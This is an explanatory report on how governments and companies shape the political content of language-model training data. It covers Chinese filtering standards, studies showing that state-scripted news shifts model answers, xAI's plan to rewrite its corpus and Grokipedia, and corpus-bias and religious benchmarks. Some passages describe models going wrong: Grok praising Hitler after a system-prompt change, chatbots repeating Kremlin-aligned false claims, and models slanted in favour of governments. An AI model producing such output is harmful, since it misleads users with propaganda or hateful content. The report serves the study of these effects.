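Reports of what companies do are mostly second-hand. According to a 2024 *Financial Times* article summarised by Ball and Hackemann, Chinese AI companies begin by filtering problematic information out of the training data and building a set of sensitive keywords. This fits the official procedure but does not show how much text the companies remove or what it is about.

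The government has also supplied text. In 2023, China blocked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and datasets. Around the same time, *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party, was developing a "mainstream values corpus". Ball and Hackemann say such datasets reflect what party leaders consider safe for training Chinese models. It is unclear which models were trained on this corpus or how much weight developers gave it. If developers only added it to a large web corpus, the training data would still contain other views, but experiments with state-scripted text suggest that even small amounts can affect a model's answers.

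The CAC reportedly requires far more test questions than the national standard recommends. Companies must reportedly prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers are safe, whereas GB/T 45654 recommends at least 2,000. The CAC also reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The standard recommends 500. These reports date from 2024, before the national standards took effect, so current requirements may differ. They suggest that regulators pay close attention to what a model says, so refusals by Chinese models are weak evidence about what was in their training data.

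Chinese companies also helped write the rules. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### The 2026 rules for AI companions

A newer draft rule applies the values test to training data directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as virtual companions. The draft (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025) told providers to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The second condition was unusual because it prescribed what the data should contain, and taken literally it would have ruled out a dataset of English chemistry papers.

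The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures dropped the draft's clause about traditional culture. Article 11 requires training data to have lawful sources and to comply with the law and the core socialist values, according to a Japanese translation (CAC, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). But the rules on output became more ideological. The final version adds two items to the draft's list of forbidden content: violations of core socialist values and "historical nihilism", a label that officials use for accounts of the past that challenge the Party's version.

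The measures apply to far fewer services than the 2023 rules, which remain in force. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants, education and question answering, as long as the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. Unlike the national standards, the measures carry their own penalties. Fines for serious cases start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and reach 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

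### Content law or censorship

These rules can be seen as ordinary Chinese content law applied to AI. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* traces the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" in TC260's earlier requirements to existing rules for online content, which list 11 illegal and 9 undesirable types. On this view, a government that forbids websites to publish something will not want companies to build chatbots that repeat it. Many of the listed risks, such as terrorism and breaches of privacy, also concern governments and developers elsewhere.

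CSET takes a harsher view, writing in the note to its translation of the GB/T 45652 draft that the draft's idea of safety includes "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule". Although CSET was describing a draft, the final GB/T 45654 also lists the political risks CSET had in mind, and the final GB/T 45652 relies on that list.

These two readings are compatible, because Chinese content law already restricts political speech. The stronger objection to the first reading is that the standards go further than a ban on publishing. Training on a banned text can help a model translate it, recognise it or argue against it, as well as repeat it. The 5 percent rule also excludes lawful text because of what else is on the same site. If 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles were on forbidden subjects, the rule would exclude its sports reports and recipes too.

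The effect of these rules on actual training data depends on enforcement. CSET writes in its note to the final GB/T 45654 that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies. Training data is also harder to check than a chatbot's answers. A regulator can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, but to check the data it needs access to the corpus and must trust that the company handed over the same text it trained on. Companies under pressure to release models quickly therefore have more reason to make sure their models' answers pass the regulator's tests than to filter every source as the standards prescribe.

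## State-controlled media in training text

China's standards bind developers in China, but the Chinese government can also influence models it does not regulate. Foreign companies train on Chinese web pages, and the state has shaped their content by deleting some articles and ordering newspapers to print others. A crawl collects this state-shaped text even if the developer applies no political filter. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that test whether this affects chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

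Researchers gathered two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries officially approved news.

### State text in corpora and in models

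In study 1, the team compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cut-off; one judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent. The team found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the leader or institution, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

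Waight and colleagues say that the share of documents containing state text, 1.64 percent, is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13 percent of documents matched, so state text was about 12 times as common. This comparison is fairer, and the difference is still large given that the two sets of source articles were similar in size.

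Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most shared passages with a state media article rather than the whole article, often on pages that combined several items. Developers therefore could not remove most of this text by blocking state outlets or deleting duplicates.

Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so in study 2 the team looked for traces of state text in the models themselves. It picked 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media, each 20 words long. It gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending. The team counted an ending as memorised if fewer than 40 percent of its characters would have to change to match the real one. Depending on the model, between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases met this test, a rate at least as high as for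 common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. With a stricter limit of 20 percent, about half of the matches remained.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because only one ending is possible. To check this, the team looked up the openings in a sample of about 9.5 million web documents. It found a single ending for 44 percent of the ordinary web phrases but for only about 6 percent of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The team also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts and found 50 cases in which a model reproduced the second half nearly word for word. Such completions are good evidence that the models had seen the wording, but they do not show where, because a model could learn a party slogan from a forum post that copied it as well as from the original article.

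### What more state text does to a model

In study 3, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. It made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 short examples of one kind of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

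The team then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each version's answer as more favourable about half the time. For the model trained on 6,400 scripted examples, or at most about 3.3 million tokens, it did so almost 80 percent of the time.

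The other two texts also raised favourability, but by less than the scripted news. The result for general web text suggests that part of the shift comes from Chinese text of any kind. The other newspaper articles covered similar topics in the same years, so the additional effect of the scripted news probably comes from how the scripts are written. However, all three texts came largely from a web censored by the Chinese state, so the experiment can measure the extra effect of scripts but not the whole effect of media control.

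The table summarises English translations of the answers that the original model and the three versions gave to two of the questions.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
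| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but with many unfair rules |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country | Yes, and the government oversees them strictly |

The answers about autocracy follow the expected order, but those about elections do not. The model trained on general web text praised the elections without reservation and described the system as multi-party, although the Communist Party allows no opposition. The model trained on other state-controlled news was the most critical. Individual answers vary a good deal, so the evidence comes from the averages over all 144 questions.

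The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese text last, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most, whereas a commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of words of other text. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute the articles' influence. The effect weakened when the team translated the instructions into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in a language can partly offset what a model learned from its corpus. The team also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1, which is now an old model too.

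Study 3 also tested only the effect of adding official text. A censoring state removes critical articles too, and the study provides little evidence about how a model changes when those are missing.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government, the effect should be strongest when users write in Chinese. In study 4, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language had been used. On questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

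With a language model as judge, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, which fits the idea that they had learned the outlook of Chinese media as well as praise for China.

In study 5, the team found the same pattern with questions from real people that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the logs, half of the political requests in Chinese were for help producing something, such as a school essay or a work document, and only 30 percent were for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore end up in text that people hand in as their own.

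These two studies measure a difference between languages, and state media is only one possible cause. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about their own government without being instructed to, and developers may train models to behave differently in different languages. The judges only chose the more favourable answer in each pair, so a slightly warmer tone counted as much as open praise. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese, which suggests that controlling a developer is far more effective than controlling the media.

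### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers. This excludes languages such as Spanish, which have media from many countries. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in both the national language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government relative to the English answers. For countries with the freest press, the two sets of answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

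This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. English pages about Turkmenistan, for example, probably come mostly from foreigners, who may be harsher about an autocracy than about a democracy. The pattern mostly held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, but those are foreign languages too. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so answers in the languages of less free countries are not just more favorable to all governments. None of these checks can separate the effect of state media from the effect of people censoring themselves or sincerely approving of their government.

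Waight and colleagues ran the original tests between 2023 and early 2025. For their companion website, they repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on models current in 2026, and the main findings held. Every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The new models also completed many more of the state phrases. But larger models memorise more of everything, so this does not mean that their corpora contain more state media. The website does not include a repeat of study 3, so the evidence that state text causes the slant still comes from older models.

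### What censorship leaves out

An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), came closer to testing deletion. It compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries but lacked pages on several subjects that Wikipedia covers, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown) and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create such pages, the site returned an error.

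They used word embeddings, a simpler technology than language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each political term, they took its average similarity to a set of positive words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of negative words:

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

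They then compared the two encyclopedias' scores and expressed the gap in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the positive words were for stability and prosperity and the negative words for chaos and decline, terms for democracy scored 0.50 lower in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, and terms for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. A general list of positive and negative words gave similar results for both. Terms for freedom scored 0.62 lower in Baidu Baike with the stability and chaos words, but about the same as in Wikipedia with the general list.

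Baidu Baike was more negative about dissidents by the first measure but more positive by the second. Yang and Roberts suspect that it contained too little text about these people to give a clear result. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to two-thirds of the 18 names they checked. If they are right, deletion mainly leaves a model with little text to learn from, and hostility has to come from the text that censors allow or add.

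Yang and Roberts also used both sets of embeddings to build programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines, and their overall accuracy differed by at most about 1 percentage point, with Baidu Baike slightly ahead. But they made different mistakes. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program built on Baidu Baike labelled it negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart labelled it correctly. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the censored text. The most accurate of the three types of program tested had the smallest gap between the two encyclopedias for headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and protest, but the gap for headlines about figures whom the Party praises was equally large in all three.

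The two encyclopedias also differ in size, authors and readers, and Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Isolating it would require comparing otherwise identical models, one of them trained with the censored material restored. Outsiders cannot restore that material because they have no list of what the censors removed.

### State media around the world

A dataset from October 2026 shows how much state media appears in web text in other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a widely used family of web corpora. They searched for the websites of state outlets and used an existing database to class each outlet as controlled or independent. State outlets supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, compared with the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found.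 A likely reason is that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while most of the matches in CulturaX were on other sites.

State media's share of pages is much higher in languages with little text online. State outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. State media is not always propaganda, and the 6.4 percent for Scottish Gaelic came entirely from independent broadcasters. But where the state controls the outlets, a model has few other sources in that language to learn from. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in such languages, particularly when most speakers live in one country.

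Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, though state media of any kind made up less than 1 percent of English pages throughout. Out of every 10,000 English pages, about 14 came from controlled outlets in 2013 and 18 in 2025, while the number from independent state outlets fell from about 22 to 1. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. These publishers removed much of the text that could have offset the controlled outlets, though they were not trying to change the political balance of training text.

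These figures also depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, which counts US government broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

State media can also reach a chatbot through retrieval, without being in its training text. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Chatbots did much worse when the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, chose topics that mainstream media barely cover. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each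 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference, because a chatbot can check a state's story against independent reporting only if such reporting exists and the chatbot can find it.

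## xAI's plan to rewrite its training corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed having a language model correct the entire training corpus of his company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". His plan would change text after the developer collects it, whereas censors and party newspapers change it beforehand.

### What Musk announced

In posts quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), Musk wrote that xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain on the result because, he said, models trained on "uncorrected data" contained too much garbage. Musk did not explain in the quoted posts who would check the rewrites or whether xAI would keep the originals.

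Musk also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included false claims, such as that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios also found Holocaust denial among the replies. Neither source reports whether xAI used any of them. xAI trains on X posts, so some replies may have entered its corpus without anyone having judged them true.

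### What xAI is known to have done

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. Under Musk's plan, this model would do the rewriting, and a later one would learn from the result. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page, gives the date of the model's training data as December 2024, which is before the announcement.

Grok's answers did change that July, but xAI had also changed Grok's system prompt. According to Czopek, the new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. A few lines of instructions may have such a large effect, so a shift in Grok's politics is weak evidence that its corpus has changed.

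xAI has published little about the training data of later models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 each describe the pretraining data in one sentence. (xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI.) Both list "data generated internally" alongside public data and data from other sources, and neither mentions rewriting.

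The company gives more detail in a disclosure form for the EU market. The July 2026 version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, filtered "for quality and safety", and using keyword rules and classifiers to remove content that may be illegal. The August update, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), also covers Grok 4.6 and adds that Grok 4.3 wrote some of the synthetic (AI-generated) data. The stated purpose is to supply examples where training data is scarce, such as in particular languages or tasks.

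No public evidence shows that xAI rewrote its corpus or trained a model on the result, but the documents do not rule it out, because "data generated internally" could include rewritten web pages. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which predates these disclosures, gave the company zero on all 20 of its measures of openness about data. xAI has also been in a dispute with California over what it must disclose.

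The data plans reported in 2026 would add new material rather than correct old material. In July, Musk said xAI would train Grok on SpaceX's engineering data, except data restricted by US arms export rules, according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups.

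### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to the announced rewrite. It had about 885,000 articles at its launch in October 2025 and over 6 million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Much of it started from existing text. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared 883,858 of the early articles with Wikipedia, cites a review by Taha Yasseri that found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia.

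Some of what Grok added was wrong. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta writes that her own Grokipedia entry originally included the claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this never happened and traces the claim to one commentator. She also quotes a count by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator, in which nearly 22 percent of Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2 percent of Wikipedia articles.

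Grok also revises its own work. DiResta and Robertson found that automated systems had made 57.8 percent of the edit requests in their sample. Most articles appear to have been rewritten on 14 March 2026. After that, the public log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles still contained them. All editing stopped around 24 April, but Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates have since resumed.

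In a discussion for Lawfare, DiResta raised the question of whether any model trains on Grokipedia, which remains open. xAI does not mention it in its disclosures, but Grokipedia is on the public web, so any crawler, including xAI's, could have collected it. Grok 4.5's pretraining text ends in January 2026, but xAI collected training data for the model until as late as June, so later training stages could have included newer articles too.

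Grokipedia is also small compared with a training corpus, so writing it is a much smaller project than rewriting everything a model learns from. If its articles averaged 5,000 tokens, 6 million of them would contain 30 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the text used for Grok 4.5. A developer could increase its influence by repeating it during training.

### How one model's mistakes spread

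In the plan Musk described, a model reads a document, decides what is wrong or missing, and writes a new version. A successor then trains on the new versions. The first model can judge what is wrong only from what it learned in training, its instructions and any sources it looks up.

Suppose 1,000 web pages give the year a bridge opened. The right year, 1923, appears on 700 of them, and the other 300 give various wrong years, so 1923 is by far the most common year in the training data. If the rewriter also has the year as 1923, it corrects the 300 pages and the corpus improves. If it has the year as 1932, it changes all 1,000 pages to 1932, leaving nothing in the corpus that contradicts the mistake.

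Suppose the corpus covers 100 such facts, each correct on 70 percent of the pages that mention it, and the rewriter is right about 95 of them. Rewriting raises the overall share of correct pages from 70 to 95 percent, but for the other five facts, the share falls from 70 percent to zero. A test of average accuracy could therefore show a large improvement even though the successor gets five facts wrong that it would have learned correctly from the original pages. If the successor rewrites the next corpus, it will probably repeat those five mistakes.

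Rewriting would be less uniform in practice, because a model misses some errors and its answers vary. But a single model tends to make the same mistake wherever a subject comes up, whereas web authors make many of their mistakes independently. Consistent errors are also harder for a successor model to detect.

A model whose training text ends in December 2024 could wrongly label a true report of a 2025 event as fabricated. Some documents are also valuable because of their errors. If a rewriter corrected a 1950 advertisement in which a doctor recommends cigarettes, the corpus would lose evidence that such advertisements existed.

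Deletion makes a view rarer in the training data, but rewriting can also attribute the opposite view to the people who held it. If a filter removes the blog post by the mother who blames a vaccine for her son's illness, the model trains on one fewer such story. A rewriter could instead keep her story but have her blame something else. If it treated the vaccine claims sent to Musk as true, it could change a paediatrician's page to warn against vaccination.

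Rewriting also takes far more computation than filtering. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having the same model read or write one. Having a model read and rewrite a corpus would therefore take about two-thirds as much computation as training a model of the same size on it, not counting any reasoning about each document. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who once worked at Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that xAI might well try.

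### The case for rewriting

Musk is right that web text contains many errors. Deleting every page with an error would discard much accurate text that a good correction would keep. Correction is most promising where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code.

Training on model-written text is also common. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the Nemotron-CC corpus, about 1.9 trillion are synthetic, much of it rephrased web text. *Recycling the Web*, the rewriting project described earlier, produced better models by mixing rewritten pages with good original ones. But developers usually ask the rewriter to improve the style and keep the information, so these results do not show that a model can reliably correct the facts in trillions of words.

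Experiments with model-generated training data give a reason to keep the original text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. The later models got worse, and rare content disappeared first. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided this decline if each generation's text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. The models in these experiments generated new text and did not revise whole documents, so a rewritten corpus might deteriorate less. Still, replacing the original text carries more of this risk than adding to it.

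### Does training text lean left?

Musk sees other chatbots as left-leaning, and a US government order on ideological bias in AI reflects a similar concern. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training text also leans left. They studied Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, three open models whose corpora barely overlap. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as neutral if it was not political or took no clear side.

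| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
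| Preference examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, but at least about 94 percent of each dataset was neutral. The imbalance was largest in the post-training data, which developers select or write themselves. Among the pretraining corpora, it was smaller in the two that Ceron and colleagues describe as more heavily curated. This is some evidence against the idea that developers' filters cause the imbalance, although the corpora also draw on different sources.

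The classifier's labels are imperfect. In a test on news articles labelled by people, it found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so it may undercount the left. It can also label neutral text as political. The test results imply that it wrongly labelled about 8 percent of the other news articles as left-leaning, a larger share than it labelled left-leaning in any of the corpora. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, most of which have nothing to do with politics, but even a small rate could account for many of the documents it flagged. A separate check, based on the known leanings of news outlets, found an imbalance in the same direction in the three corpora it covered.

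This study covers more kinds of political text than earlier work on C4. According to Ceron and colleagues, a 2026 study by You and colleagues searched C4 for keywords on very specific topics, a method that cannot show the overall balance of a corpus.

### What a correlation over eight issues can support

Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order. For each issue, they counted the documents that supported a policy and those that opposed it, and calculated

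stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it. To get comparable scores for the models, the team used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. It asked each model about each statement 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions.

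The correlation between the data's stances and the models' averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. If each model family counts once, the mean is about 0.82. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so the margins of error are wide. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. That is good evidence of some relationship, but the interval is too wide to estimate its strength precisely.

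The results also do not show that a model got its opinions from its own corpus. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at an average of 0.96, so a model that matches one will tend to match the others. Falcon 2's stances would have to correlate at about 0.7 or higher with any corpus that similar to its own, even one it never trained on. A stronger test would compare models trained on corpora with clearly different politics. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish cause. The experiment with Chinese state-scripted news is better evidence that political text can change a model's answers, because the researchers controlled the text they trained the model on.

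The study supports part of Musk's complaint, since the text it sampled leans left by its measure. But it did not test whether left-leaning documents contain more errors than right-leaning ones, so it does not show that the corpus needs correcting. A developer who only wanted equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents could remove some of the left-leaning ones instead of rewriting anything. In Dolma 3, that would mean removing about 1.7 percent of the sample.

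## Models built for religious believers and for critics of mainstream medicine

While Musk wants to change what one widely used chatbot tells everyone, smaller groups are building chatbots for people who already share their beliefs. The technology company Gloo sells AI to churches, the Catholic firm Longbeard runs a chatbot that answers from Church documents, and Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health site Natural News, has released a model called Enoch. The builders promise models shaped by their community's own texts, but most of these systems run on a large company's general model, already trained on text the community distrusts.

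### What believers find missing

Many believers complain that chatbots give purely secular advice on personal questions. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) tested this by putting 150 questions to 27 models. The researchers came from four religious universities (Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) and worked together as the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Their questions did not mention religion but concerned matters that religions often address, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. An AI judge gave full marks to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. Only about 8 percent of the answers did.

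The team also asked 1,125 US adults to rate ten questions each on whether an answer would refer to religion, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that, on grief and loss, people expected religion 59 percent of the time and the models mentioned it 16 percent of the time. The figures were 55 and 10 percent for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45 and 5 percent for ethics.

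These gaps are larger than a fair sample of questions would give, because the team started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people's ratings and the models' answers differed most. Each question had only about 32 ratings, so this selection also favoured questions that people rated highly by chance. The average rating was close to 3, which meant "maybe", although Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that most people expect religious perspectives. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, so it did not measure what people expect or want from a chatbot.

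The scoring also has problems. The team presents one published answer as containing no religion, although it suggested that a user who regretted past mistakes talk to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself about grief, listing it in one place among the topics with the most mentions of religion and in another among those with the fewest. That inconsistency weakens its conclusion that models bring up religion for abstract questions but neglect it for practical ones. The broader finding that models seldom bring up religion unprompted is better supported, because they generally left it out across all 343 questions.

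Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether chatbots favour some religions over others. They told 20 models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. For each group, the team compared the average rating for joining with the average rating for leaving:

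asymmetry = average over all groups of |joining − leaving|

A model that encouraged every change equally, or discouraged every change equally, would score 0. All 20 models showed repeatable asymmetries, and Grok 4.20 showed the largest. On average, the models encouraged joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í Faith and were less encouraging about leaving them. They did the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues do not call this bias because some differences may have good reasons, such as that some religions do not accept converts.

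This result complicates the complaint that chatbots are secular. Models rarely bring up religion themselves, but when a user does, they tend to respond more warmly to becoming Catholic than to becoming an atheist.

### A Christian benchmark from a company that sells Christian models

Gloo has tried to measure how far chatbots' answers depart from a Christian outlook. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes its FAI-C benchmark, which has 807 questions on seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. Gloo had two sets of AI judges score 20 models' answers. One set used broad criteria meant to suit many worldviews, while the other played Christian experts and rewarded "biblical grounding".

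| Area | Broad criteria | Christian criteria | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 11 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 21 |
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 31 |
| Overall | 78 | 61 | 17 |

In one example, a user struggles to forgive a close friend. Two answers encouraged forgiveness, but for different reasons. One recommended journaling, therapy and time, and did well on the broad criteria but poorly on the Christian ones. The other cited the Bible's Letter to the Ephesians, suggested prayer and talking to a pastor, and scored well on the Christian criteria.

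Skytland and colleagues call the models' usual outlook "Procedural Secularism", meaning that the models avoid religious commitments, put individual choice first and rely on the language of therapy. They argue that repeated exposure to such answers gradually shapes a user's moral outlook, though the benchmark tests only the answers, not their effect on users.

The 17-point drop reflects the change of criteria as much as any fault in the models. Judges looking for Buddhist or Marxist reasoning would presumably mark the same answers down. Skytland and colleagues accept that the scores are relative to the chosen criteria. But in Gloo's (2025) press release launching the benchmark, Skytland described leading models as "not equipped to handle Christian concepts with depth or accuracy". The paper is less critical, and reports that models still score highly on factual questions and can write from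 a Christian standpoint when asked.

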